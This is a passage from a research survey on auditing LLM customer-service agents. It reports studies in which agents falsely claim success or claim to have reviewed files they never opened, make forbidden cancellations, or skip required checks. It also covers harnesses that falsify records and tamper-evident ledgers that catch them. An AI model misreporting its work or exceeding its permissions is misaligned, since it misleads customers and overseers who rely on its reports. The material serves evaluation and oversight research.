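Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they duplicated a write. Some could not have known about the duplicate, because the original write took effect only after their last check. R6 applies either way because it compares the report with the database, but the repair differs. An agent that ignores an error needs better instructions or a better model, but the tool needs improving if the agent cannot see the refund.

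False reports are also common without injected faults. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 published τ²-bench runs from eight model families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Of the 393 failed airline runs, 45% ended with a claim of success, and these made up roughly one in ten of all airline runs. The share of failed runs that ended this way was 48% in retail and 3% in telecom, where the customer can check the result on the simulated phone. Advani suggests that this independent check may discourage false claims, but only one domain had it, so other differences could explain the gap.

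Advani identified the claims by matching phrases in the last message, and human readers agreed with 91.5% of a sample of the labels. The method does not compare each claim with the database. If an agent cancels an ineligible ticket and truthfully says so, the method could count this as a false report, because the run failed and the agent claimed success. Some of the failures may also come from the faulty expected answers that Sierra later corrected.

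LLM judges were poor at finding these runs. Advani measured how well each judge ranked false successes above real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No judge exceeded 0.65, largely because confident closing language misled them. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83. The airline can check its refunds with a program instead. If the agent states that it refunded $240 for K7P2, the program can look for exactly one matching row.

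An agent's claim to have read something is harder to check this way, because reading doesn't change the database. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files and used the trace to see which files they had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs the agent missed at least one file, and in 52.8% of those incomplete runs it explicitly claimed a full review. An airline agent can similarly claim to have checked the fare rules without opening them, and only the trace would show that it hadn't.

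### Confirming that the fault reached the agent

A scheduled fault does not always occur. Kraishan's missing-tool fault took effect in only 71% of its trials, because in the others the agent never called the tool. Kraishan excluded the trials without a call, since counting them as recoveries would have made the agents look better. Xu could not verify that 500 injected response losses and delays had occurred on each of two computers, and had to run a new experiment that recorded a receipt for every fault.

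A fault can occur without reaching the model. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for testing agents that operate software through its screens while the data changes. In one task, the agent books a clinic appointment, and the clinic's location changes after the agent has seen it. EnvOS makes separate log entries when the application serves the page and when the model receives the observation. If the location changes before the model receives the old one, the agent never held stale information, and the run does not test what it was meant to test. The log cannot show whether the model understood what it received.

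EnvOS checks whether a run is valid before scoring it. If the model's provider fails to deliver the promised input, EnvOS excludes the run and may replace it, within a limit set in advance. If the agent uses up its permitted actions, the run is valid and counts as a failure. Setting these rules beforehand prevents a tester from discarding inconvenient failures as technical problems.

With these checks in place, Claude Opus 5 booked the right appointment in none of 16 tasks when nothing announced the change. It succeeded in two when given a reminder and a link to the record, and in 15 when the confirmation page showed the new location. In an insurance task whose instructions mentioned the policy in force at approval, it succeeded in all ten cases without any announcement. The samples are small, but the results suggest that `cancel_reservation` should show the current reservation before the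 agent cancels it.

In the airline's lost-acknowledgement test, the tester needs evidence that the payment system made the refund, that the injector withheld the reply, and that the timeout appeared in the model's next input. If the harness retried silently and passed on only the second reply, the model never received an error. A double refund in that run still breaks R5, because the harness is part of the agent system, but the run doesn't show how the model handles timeouts.

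The tester should also record what the agent could have learned after the fault. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same fault and the same result even though a later tool call exposed the error in only one of them. An agent that ignores a correct booking time needs a different repair from one that never receives it.

### Outages and long runs

Most of these experiments inject one fault into a short run. Half of Kraishan's faults occurred by the third tool call, and Li's longest task has about ten writes. A single early fault leaves the agent with a short conversation and working tools, so recovery may be easier in these tests than in practice.

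*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) gives each tool step a probability λ of a fault. If the steps are independent, the probability of at least one fault in n steps is 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ = 0.1, this is 27% for three steps and 65% for ten. Longer tasks therefore have more faults on average, but because each fault is drawn separately, this method does not represent an outage, in which several tools fail together for the same reason.

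Suppose the airline's payment system goes down just after the agent has cancelled K7P2. `issue_refund` and `list_refunds` both time out, so the agent can't issue a refund or check whether one has already gone through. If the handover tool depends on the same system, the agent can't reach a human either, and R6 does not cover this case. Li tested a small part of this problem with a human operator who never answered, and the duplicate rate hardly changed, at 26% compared with 28% when the operator replied. Li, Kraishan and Xu did not test an outage across several services or a fault after dozens of steps. The airline can create such a case by disabling all payment tools late in a conversation about several bookings, but it first has to decide what the agent should tell the customer when no human is available.

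## Auditing what the agent actually changed

An outcome audit compares what changed during a run with what the specification permitted and what the agent told the customer. After an outage, the trace may contain little more than timeouts, but the database still shows whether the customer lost her flight and whether she got a refund. The airline can run the audit in its live service as well as in tests.

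### From two copies of the database to a finding

The audit has five steps:

1. Copy the database before the run and again afterwards.
2. List every difference between the copies.
3. Match each change to a permission in the specification.
4. Look for required changes that are missing.
5. Compare the result with what the agent told the customer.

Suppose a customer asks to cancel two reservations. K7P2 is a flexible $240 ticket, and T9WD is an inflexible $310 ticket that she booked a month ago. The agent ends the conversation with "I have cancelled both reservations, and you will receive $550."

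| Difference between the copies | Specification | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| K7P2 goes from active to cancelled | R3.2 permits it | Permitted |
| T9WD goes from active to cancelled | R3.1 forbids it | Forbidden write |
| A new $310 refund for T9WD | R5 requires a refund after a cancellation | Follows from the forbidden write |
| No refund for K7P2 | R5 requires $240 | Required change missing |

The agent promised $550 and the database records $310, so its reply also breaks R6. A list of changes alone would not show the missing refund, so step 4 is separate.

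The copies have to cover everything the agent can change. If they contain only this customer's reservations, the audit will miss a cancellation of another customer's reservation, K7P3. Comparing two copies can also miss a write that the agent later reverses. If the agent cancels T9WD and then reinstates it, the copies match, although the agent made two writes and R3.1 forbade the first. The database's log of writes shows both, provided the agent could not edit it. In a live service, the log also distinguishes the agent's changes from those that staff or customers made at the same time. A delayed refund may arrive after the second copy is made, so the airline should read the refunds table again later.

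In a test, the harness should take the second copy before any scoring code runs. *AgentEval* (2026), an assessment method that shares its name with Lin and colleagues' testing tool, records the agent's tool calls and the changed state before it replays the benchmark's expected actions. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes an error caused by reading the state too late. The scoring function in τ-bench loads the expected solution into the database and leaves it there. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own runner, but Chen's harness read the database after scoring and so checked the expected solution instead of the agent's work.

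Step 3 may need facts that the agent never saw. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes breaches in which an action looks normal, but whether it is allowed depends on something hidden from the model, such as the true identity of a document's recipient. Suppose the airline also prohibited cancellations during a fraud investigation, and only the fraud department could see which bookings were under investigation. If the agent cancelled one of those bookings, the trace would show no sign of a breach. The auditor would need the fraud department's records to find it, and the airline would have to give the agent or the tool access to those records to prevent another.

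Checking whether each change was permitted also helps when a correct run reaches its goal in an unexpected way. Comparing the database with a single expected state can fail such a run. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports eight valid solutions that the state checkers of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, did not recognise.

### Expected writes and actual writes

Each possible change falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the agent should have made it and whether it did:

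| | Agent made the write | Agent did not make the write |
|---|---|---|
| **Write expected** | Correct action: cancelling K7P2 | Missed action: refusing to cancel K7P2 |
| **No write expected** | Forbidden write: cancelling T9WD | Correct refusal: declining to cancel T9WD |

The wrongly granted cancellation of T9WD, a breach of R3, belongs in the bottom left cell.

The tester should fill in this table for each reservation. If it were filled in once for the whole conversation, the run would count as a correct action despite the forbidden cancellation, because the agent was expected to make a write and made one. The top left cell also doesn't show whether the content of a write was correct. A refund of $204 instead of $240 would still be counted there.

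### Four evaluators on the same runs

Im compared this table with three other ways of scoring an agent. Agents running on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini worked through 50 airline and 40 retail tasks from τ²-bench. Each did every task three times under four settings for gates, which are safeguards that intervene before a write. This gave 2 × 90 × 3 × 4 = 2,160 runs, and Im scored each of them in four ways:

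- State scoring, the benchmark's own method, compared the final database and the required actions with the expected answer.
- An LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini, read the transcript without the policy or the expected answer.
- The same judge read the transcript together with the policy.
- A simple rule, which Im calls the boundary evaluator, checked whether the task expected any write and whether the tool log contained a successful one. It passed correct actions and correct refusals, and it used no model.

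The judge without the policy gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it read the same run twice, but it agreed with state scoring on only 56.2% of runs. Consistency is not evidence of accuracy, since a judge that passed every run would also be perfectly consistent. The disagreement was mostly in one direction, with the judge passing 929 of the 1,007 runs that state scoring failed.

To find out which verdicts were right, Im and a colleague separately labelled 120 runs without seeing the evaluators' verdicts or the expected answers. For each run, they judged whether the agent had handled the task correctly, whether the final state complied with the policy, and whether the agent had been right to make or withhold a write. They disagreed on at least one question in 62 runs and resolved those disagreements in a meeting. The table shows how often each evaluator agreed with the final labels,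 weighted to represent all 2,160 runs. The last two columns concern the task label.

| Evaluator | Task | Policy | Write decision | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State scoring | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% |
| Judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% | 39.9% | 1.8% |
| Judge with policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% | 37.8% | 0.0% |
| Simple rule | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% | 21.6% | 1.9% |

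The policy column is the least informative. Answering "compliant" for every run would have matched the labels 68.8% of the time, more often than any of the four evaluators did. The two annotators also had trouble with this criterion, agreeing on 65.0% of the runs at first and 74.2% after they clarified it.

The annotators confirmed a forbidden write in 11 of the 120 runs. The judge passed all 11, whether or not it was given the policy. Im had shortened long transcripts to fit a length limit, so the judge might have missed the relevant passage, but with full transcripts it still passed 10 without the policy and all 11 with it. State scoring and the simple rule caught all 11.

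The simple rule was certain to catch all 11 runs. A run counted among them only if the task expected no write, the agent made one, and the annotators considered that decision wrong. The rule tests the first two conditions. The result still shows that the judge missed a serious error that a program can find without reading the conversation. The 53 runs in which the annotators considered the write decision wrong for any reason are a harder test. The rule caught 24 of these and state scoring caught 40, while the judge caught 8 without the policy and 9 with it. In 25 of the 29 runs that the rule missed, the agent made an expected write but got its content or timing wrong.

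### Stronger judges

Im also gave the full transcripts of the 120 labelled runs to stronger models. There were 55 runs that the annotators considered correct on all three questions, so the table shows both kinds of mistake:

| Evaluator | Forbidden writes passed, out of 11 | Correct runs failed, out of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
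| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| State scoring | 0 | 9 |

Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly better than the smaller judges and agreed with the task label in 73.7% of runs. This is close to the simple rule's 76.6%, but the sample is too small to show that the two are equally good. With the policy, it caught every forbidden write but also marked most of the correct runs as failures. Im concludes that the policy made it stricter but no better at telling correct runs from incorrect ones.

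Part of that strictness may come from the annotators' definition of compliance, which considered only the final state and ignored missteps the agent had corrected along the way. A judge that reads the whole policy may fail a run for such a misstep. Most of the full-mark Claude runs that Sharma and colleagues examined broke some procedural rule, so a strict judge would find many violations. All the judges came from one provider and used a similar prompt, so the airline cannot assume that its own judge makes the same mistakes. It can estimate how often its judge is wrong from a sample labelled by people and correct its pass rate accordingly.

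### Knowing whether a write was expected

The simple rule requires someone to decide beforehand whether each task calls for a write. Im took these decisions from the benchmark's expected actions and suggests that a deployed service could specify them for each type of request. A single rule per request type is too coarse for cancellations, because the same request calls for a write on K7P2 and a refusal on T9WD. The airline can instead calculate eligibility from the ticket type and booking time in the first copy of the database. It still needs the conversation to know whether an eligible customer changed her mind.

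The expected answer may also be wrong or disputable. Sierra's corrections included all seven of the ambiguous airline tasks. Cao calculates a 1.6% probability of this happening by chance, which supports the view that the tasks' expected answers were not uniquely correct. If a task wrongly lists no expected write, the rule reports a forbidden write whenever the agent makes a change the customer was entitled to. State scoring has the same weakness because it uses the same expected actions.

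Once the airline has settled these expectations, the check takes little enough effort to repeat for every new version of the agent. Im proposes rerunning the test cases, calculating the four labels from the stored traces, and sending a human reviewer only the runs whose label changed.

### Why Im's gates did not help

Without gates, the agents made a forbidden write in 60 of 540 runs (11.1%), 58 of them in the 300 airline runs and 2 in the 240 retail runs. Im suggests that the tasks may explain this difference, because the airline policy requires the agent to refuse under many conditions and the tasks prompt it to break those rules.

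The three gate settings built on each other. In the first, a model checked each proposed write against the policy, but the write went ahead even if the model found a violation. In the second, the agent received that finding and could revise the write twice, but its last version went ahead regardless. Only the third could block a write, by ending the conversation and handing the customer to a human.

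Im compared the third setting with no gates. Among airline runs with GPT-4.1-mini, 11 had a forbidden write only without gates and 4 only with them. With GPT-4.1, there were 9 of each. In retail, where there was little to prevent, the gates seemed to do harm. With GPT-4.1, 17 runs went from a right to a wrong write decision and 4 from wrong to right. None of these differences was statistically significant after Im corrected for eight comparisons.

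The traces suggest this happened because the checking model received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one retail run, the order's status appeared at character 950, so the model rejected a legitimate change five times because it could not confirm it. In another, the shortened conversation left out the step in which the customer proved her identity. Im traced the fault in these two runs but did not measure how many others it affected.

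Other gates have done better on the same kind of task. In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested PolicyGuard, a gate that reads the full conversation before each write, with an agent running on GPT-5.4. With the gate, the agent passed all four attempts on 100% of airline tasks where it had to avoid a forbidden write, up from 75.0%. On tasks that required a permitted write, the share stayed at 19.2%.

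*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested a gate that uses coded rules. In 100 airline runs, the researchers found no executed write that violated the ruleset, and the gate blocked none of the 49 writes in the benchmark's expected solutions. Checking a gate against a ruleset mostly confirms that it works as built, since a rule missing from the set would go unnoticed. Im's result is therefore evidence against one implementation, and it gives the airline good reason to test what information its own gate receives.

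### Near misses

An agent can also make a permitted write without first checking that it is permitted. Suppose it cancels K7P2 without opening the reservation. The ticket happens to be flexible, so the final state is right, and the run passes both state scoring and the simple rule. An agent that skips this check could wrongly cancel another customer's non-flexible ticket.

The risk depends on how often the agent skips the eligibility check and how often the check would have blocked the cancellation. For example, an agent might skip the check in a quarter of cancellation requests and cancel the ticket each time. If a fifth of those tickets are ineligible, then 0.25 × 0.2 = 5% of requests end in a forbidden write. A test set with few ineligible tickets would show far fewer forbidden writes.

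Near misses can also involve the content of a write. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) expresses the airline's refund rule as a condition on where the amount came from. The number in the refund call must depend on an earlier lookup of the same reservation. An agent breaks this rule if it refunds $240 because the customer mentioned that price, even if the price is correct.

According to Im, *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) found hidden policy violations in 8% to 17% of state-changing calls in the τ²-bench airline domain, even though the final state matched the expected one. Kang and colleagues later measured much higher rates. They counted the writes in passing runs that lacked a required earlier read:

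| Agent | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Without guidance | 25.4% | 47.6% |
| With PolicyGuide | 15.6% | 34.7% |

PolicyGuide turns the policy into a flowchart, tracks each request's position in it, and shows the agent which step is missing. It reduced near misses in both domains, but more than a third of the retail writes still lacked a required read.

The two studies do not show that agents have become more careless, because they tested different agents against different lists of required checks and may have used different denominators. Kang and colleagues counted only writes in passing runs. If an agent makes 100 writes, 60 of them in passing runs, and 12 of those 60 lack a check, the rate is 12% of all writes but 20% of the writes in passing runs. The gap between airline and retail probably exists because a retail agent has more steps to skip. Kang and colleagues found that procedural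 requirements make up 67.4% of the airline policy and almost all of the retail policy.

### Judging outcomes, procedure or both

There is a good case for judging outcomes alone. The customer and the airline mainly care about flights and money, and a program can compare two copies of a database without interpreting a conversation. People also agree more on outcomes than on procedure. On their first attempt, Im and the second annotator agreed on 84.2% of task labels but only 65.0% of policy labels. Many procedural breaches are trivial, such as writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. If an agent fails for these, it might be replaced by one that follows every procedure but refunds the wrong amount.

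But a breach of R2 or R4, which protect the customer's data and her right to decide, may not show in the final state. Kang and colleagues point out that in telecom an agent can go through a whole troubleshooting sequence without making any writes itself. They also argue that a check at the moment of the write comes too late to make up for a step the agent has already skipped.

An agent can also reach the right outcome by luck. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) separates whether a claimed result occurred from whether the information the agent acquired supported it. The database can show whether K7P2 was cancelled, but only the trace can show whether the agent had seen that the ticket was flexible.

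He and colleagues therefore count a run as successful only if the environment reflects the intended result and every tool call follows the specification. Their system, SOTERIA, followed every rule in 207 tasks with four models, while the alternatives they tested reached at most 93%. SOTERIA blocks calls that break the same rules, so its perfect score largely follows from its design. This definition of success is useful even without SOTERIA, and it suits the airline, whose specification contains both kinds of rule.

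The airline should report the two results both separately and together. Suppose 90 of 100 runs end in the right state, 80 follow every mandatory step, and 74 do both. The compliance score is then 74%, and the separate scores show that procedure needs more work than outcomes. Procedural scores are a poor substitute for an outcome check. Sharma and colleagues used scores on rules about the agent's replies to predict which runs would fail the benchmark, and reached only 0.68, where 0.5 is chance.

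### When the evidence does not settle the question

Sometimes the auditor cannot reach a verdict, for example because the second copy of the database is missing or because the refund was still pending when the harness made that copy. Counting such a run as a pass hides possible breaches, and counting it as a fail blames the agent for a gap in the records.

Gao and Zhou (2026), in *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?*, use three labels. A record passes if the stored evidence supports the claimed result, fails if the evidence contradicts it, and is unknown if the evidence is insufficient. With P passes and U unknowns among N records, the score is a range:

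P/N to (P + U)/N

The lower end is the pass rate if every unknown run failed, and the upper end is the pass rate if every one passed. Suppose the airline audits 300 runs and finds 240 passes, 40 fails and 20 unknowns. The lower end is 240/300 = 80.0%, and the upper end is (240 + 20)/300 = 86.7%. Leaving out the unknown runs would give 240/280 = 85.7%, but this assumes that they pass as often as the others. That assumption may well be wrong, because a timeout can both damage the record and confuse the agent.

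Gao and Zhou applied this to completed runs from five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Reported score | Range supported by evidence | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-bench retail | 77.0% | 70.7% to 71.0% | 0.3% |
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 61.0% | 15.9% to 65.9% | 50.0% |
| AgentDojo | 80.7% | 63.7% to 80.3% | 16.7% |
| AppWorld (app interfaces) | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0.0% |
| MiniWoB (small web tasks) | 40.0% | 39.3% | 0.0% |

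An audit of τ³-bench retail covered 300 records. According to Chen, only one lacked evidence of the final state, but in 24 the benchmark's reward disagreed with the recorded actions. Gao and Zhou report that the scoring could accept runs in which a required action had failed or the state was inconsistent. The reported score corresponds to 231 passes, and the lower end of the range to 212. If all 24 disagreements had changed a pass to a fail, at most 207 passes would have remained, so some must have left the score unchanged or raised it.

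Half of AndroidWorld's records did not contain the state of the phone after the run, so its reported score lies within a range of possible scores 50 percentage points wide. The evidence for the τ³-bench score is almost complete, but it contradicts the reported score.

The range covers only missing evidence. It is not a margin of error, so it would be just as narrow for three complete records as for 300. It also assumes that the auditor labelled the decided records correctly. Chen notes that this kind of audit does not test whether the scoring code would detect a fault in itself. The AppWorld range supports the reported score exactly, yet Gao and Zhou found blind spots in the benchmark's scoring when they applied stricter checks.

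An LLM judge may award points when the supporting evidence is missing. In *OmniStepBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found judges doing this for empty outputs and for runs in which the agent had done nothing of substance. They used fixed rules to flag suspicious scores, gave the flagged runs to a second judge from a different model family, and set 143 unsupported scores to zero across the benchmark's 9,218 runs. A zero is right if the record shows that the agent never produced the required file, but if the harness failed to save the file, the result should be recorded as unknown.

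The airline can test whether its auditor relies on the agent's own account by removing evidence from a copy of a record. If the auditor still passes the run without the refunds table, it is relying on that account. *AgentEval* includes such a step. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, removing the screenshots changed 12 verdicts by one judge and 13 by another. It also roughly halved the number of wrongly failed runs that either judge could identify.

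An auditor can sometimes collect missing evidence after the run. If the airline's 20 unknown runs all had a pending refund, the airline can read the refunds table again a day later. Suppose 15 of the refunds have arrived correctly, 3 have failed without a handover and 2 are still pending. The airline now has 255 passes and 2 unknowns, which narrows the range to 85.0% to 85.7%.

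## Keeping a record of the run that an outsider can check

The airline can read its refunds table at any time, but an outsider settling a dispute can usually read only what the airline hands over. Suppose a customer complains to her bank that the agent cancelled K7P2 without her consent. The airline sends the bank a trace in which she writes "Yes, cancel K7P2" just before the cancellation. The trace satisfies R4, but the agent harness wrote it, and it would look the same if the harness had recorded a message she never sent.

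### What the record has to contain

To check the rules afterwards, an auditor needs at least this:

| Rule | Contents of the record |
|---|---|
| R2 | Who the customer was, how the agent identified her, and the arguments, results and order of all lookups |
| R3 | Ticket type, booking time, cancellation time, and the reservation before and after the write |
| R4 | The agent's proposal, the customer's full reply, the reservation it concerned, and the times of both |
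| R5 | The fare, every refund call with its amount and idempotency key, and the refunds table before and after |
| R6 | Every attempt (including retries by the harness), every error, the handover, and the agent's last message beside the final state |

The record must also include the versions of the model, the harness, the tools and the policy. If the airline amends R3 in June to exclude departed flights, an auditor looking at a cancellation from May has to know which text the agent received. The record must identify who took each action, too. If the agent and the airline's staff share a database account, an auditor cannot tell from the log which of them cancelled a reservation.

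Some faults are visible before any run. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, compared what auditing methods can find from an agent's configuration, from a growing trace and from a finished one:

| Evidence | Question | Measure | Trivial method | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Which capabilities does the task not need? | F1 | 0.601 | 0.695 |
| Growing trace, τ-bench | Will the run fail? | ROC-AUC | 0.498 | 0.645 |
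| Finished trace, τ-bench | Did the run fail? | ROC-AUC | 0.498 | 0.665 |
| Finished trace, Who&When | Which step went wrong? | Share of first guesses that are right | 0.119 | 0.452 |

F1 combines the share of flagged capabilities that are unnecessary with the share of unnecessary capabilities that are flagged. ROC-AUC measures how well a method ranks failed runs above successful ones; random ranking scores 0.5 on average. The rows use different data and labels, so a higher number in one row does not mean its question is easier.

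The airline's configuration would show that the agent has an unnecessary tool for changing staff rotas, but not that the agent skipped a confirmation, because that happens only in a run. The τ-bench scores are low even with the whole trace, and Zhao and colleagues point out that a low score alone does not show whether the record or the method is at fault. The airline can check R3.1 without a general detector.

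The configuration scores also warrant some caution, because in one of the six sources the capability that the task needed was always listed first. A rule based only on list order found all 510 unnecessary capabilities in that source with no false alarms.

### Hash chains and signatures

The usual way to protect a record is to make later changes visible. A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same hash, and with a good function nobody can find a second text that gives it too. A hash chain uses this in four steps:

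1. The harness hashes the first entry e₁ together with a fixed starting value h₀, which gives h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ e₁). The sign ‖ joins two texts.
2. It hashes every later entry together with the hash before it: hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ).
3. It sends the latest hash to somebody outside the airline, such as a public timestamping service.
4. An auditor later recomputes the chain from the first entry and compares the last hash with the one held outside.

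If e₁ is the customer's "yes", e₂ the cancellation and e₃ the refund, a later edit to e₁ changes h₁, h₂ and h₃. Without the third step this protects very little, because whoever controls the log can edit an entry and recompute every hash after it.

The harness signs the last hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this record.

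Neither method tests whether an entry was true when the harness wrote it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with aider, an open-source coding agent. They added a hash chain to aider's harness and made the harness write a false record in each of 28 runs. In 14 runs, the harness left out a reply by the model. In the other 14, it added a false claim that the model had said every test passed. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

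### What existing frameworks keep

The same study examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks for a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. None had one. Three kept an append-only log written by the framework itself, and the other 13 kept nothing similar. A language model read the code and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 and also found no framework that qualified. The sample is mostly coding agents with public source code, so the findings do not establish what closed products keep.

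Records can also be wrong without any tampering. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sends several, the harness rejects the whole reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 unmodified runs with GPT-5.5, the saved records looked complete but omitted 37 of 412 tool calls, across 19 runs, for this and similar reasons. In the airline's case, a harness like this could omit an attempt to cancel an ineligible ticket, which the tester wanted to count even though it never ran.

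### Can a careful reader notice?

Dai and colleagues changed one place in each of 115 records, by removing, rewriting or inventing an entry. They then asked three models and a panel of people whether each copy had been altered:

| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Clean originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.2% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.7% | 20.0% |
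| People, majority of three | 36.5% | 9.6% |

Gemini's detection rate is high mostly because it flags records readily, whether or not they were altered. The gap between its detection and false-alarm rates is 43.5 points, the same as Claude's. Claude's rates would still be a poor basis for an audit. If 10 of the airline's 1,000 records were altered, Claude would flag about 5 of them, along with about 51 clean ones.

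The rates apply to careful alterations. The researchers had fixed their method five times, until Claude Sonnet 5 could no longer reliably identify the altered copy in a pair. That may have made the task harder for Claude than for the others. Missing entries were especially hard to notice. When asked directly whether a record was faithful, Claude doubted 7 of the 14 aider records with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones. It doubted all 14 records with the invented sentence, probably because that sentence described a test run for which the record contained no output.

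From the record, the three models named the software fault that the agent had worked on in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less from the final code alone. But they misjudged how much of their evidence rested on more than the agent's own words. Claude classified 86.7% of the passages it cited this way, while a mechanical check of who wrote each passage put the share at 68.8%. For Gemini, the figures were 96.2% and 41.1%. An LLM judge that calls the airline's record "well supported" may therefore be repeating what the agent claimed.

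### A second, independent ledger

A harness has to call the model and act on its environment. Dai and colleagues placed a separate logging process at both points. A proxy between the harness and the model stored every request and reply, and the test environment logged every program started and every file changed. The harness could not write to this ledger, which was hash-chained and timestamped by an outside service.

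A program then compared the two accounts in both directions. A ledger entry with no counterpart in the harness's record is an omission, and an entry in the harness's record with no counterpart in the ledger is an invention or a rewrite.

| Test | Alterations reported | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, two more harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |
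| DeepSeek V4 Pro, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |

The first row is the strongest evidence, because the researchers had fixed all the rules before these runs. The ledger also exposed tool calls that SWE-agent had in fact left out of 15 of those 84 records. In the second row, the scoring script chosen beforehand misread one harness's export and would have given 47. The third row depends on exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes without sending it to the model. The researchers added some of these exemptions after reading the records, and with only the earlier ones, 37 clean records were flagged.

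To test whether the checks were too lenient, the researchers compared 199 clean records with ledgers from different tasks, and the program flagged every one. They also gave a model the rules and asked it to invent entries that would pass. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine message passed. A repaired rule caught all 50 attempts in a second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

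A harness can also give the model false results. In 14 runs, Dai and colleagues had it report failed tests as passed, so the false result entered the model traffic and then the ledger. The environment's log still recorded the test program's failing exit code. It revealed the discrepancy in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, and showed none in 14 comparison runs. For the airline, the payment provider's list of refunds serves the same purpose as the environment's log. If the harness tells the model that a failed refund succeeded, a log of their exchange will contain the same false report.

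The proxy would not be enough to settle the disputed cancellation. Customer messages reach the model through the harness, and the comparison ignores text that the harness sends as a prompt, because no outsider has seen where that text came from. An invented "Yes, cancel K7P2" would appear in both records, so the airline's chat service would have to log what the customer typed before the harness receives it.

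The hash in the researchers' ledger covers the content and order of entries but not their timestamps. Somebody with full control of the database could therefore move a cancellation from 25 hours after booking to 23 without breaking the chain. Adding the time to the hashed text is a small change that R3 makes necessary.

The method also depends on the honesty of whoever runs the ledger. The model provider's own copies of the calls allow a partial check. OpenAI's stored copies of all 708 model calls matched the ledger exactly for the first row of the table, but for the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of calls. All of these results come from coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and nobody has yet tested such a ledger on a customer-service agent.

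### What a second writer costs

The computing overhead is modest. The ledger must hold about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks, but the researchers' version took up 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step. The proxy added a median delay of about a millisecond per call.

Access is the larger burden, because the second writer has to read all traffic between the harness and the model, and the airline has to block every other route to the model. Dai and colleagues confined each run to a network whose only exit was the proxy, and gave the two writers separate database accounts. To convince an outsider, the airline would also have to put the ledger under the control of people who do not run the agent.

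The study's tasks contained no personal data, so it did not have to address privacy. An airline's ledger would give a second party a copy of customers' names, email addresses and travel plans. The airline could instead store only a hash of each message in the ledger and disclose the text in a dispute. It would have to add a random value to each message before hashing, because otherwise anybody could guess a short message such as "yes", hash it and look for a match. An auditor could then confirm a disclosed message and notice if one was missing, but could not recover the missing text.

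### Towards a common standard

Official guidance has begun to include records of this kind. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten design tenets for agent identity systems on 27 October 2026. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets give each agent its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and call for a tamper-evident trail that the agent cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet. If "agent" means only the model, a hash-chained log written by the harness might qualify, even though aider's 28 false records were in a log of that kind.

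*Agent Accountability* (Mih, 2026) proposes a way for an outsider to reach a verdict. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anybody can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. In late August 2026, the IETF listed version 00, dated 31 July, as an individual submission outside its publication streams. The draft expires on 1 February 2027 unless somebody updates or replaces it, and the IETF asks people to cite such drafts only as work in progress.

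Mih defines conformance by what a disinterested third party can derive from the records, so the airline's own statement that a run complied counts for nothing. A manifest, written beforehand, lists the records that a case requires and who has to supply each. For K7P2, the chat service might supply the confirmation, the booking system the cancellation and the payment provider the refund. The verifier then works through three levels:

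1. It recomputes hashes to establish that each record is intact and that references between records lead to the right ones.
2. It checks each record against the rules for its type.
3. It checks relations between the records, for example that the customer who confirmed is the one who owns the reservation, and derives the overall result by a fixed rule. If the refund record is missing, it cannot accept the case.

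Two conforming verifiers given the same records, manifest and rules must return the same result. No model may take part in verification. An LLM judge could decide beforehand whether "ok, and how long will the refund take?" was a confirmation, and its verdict could be included as a signed record. Every verifier would then reach the same conclusion from that record, even if the judge was wrong.

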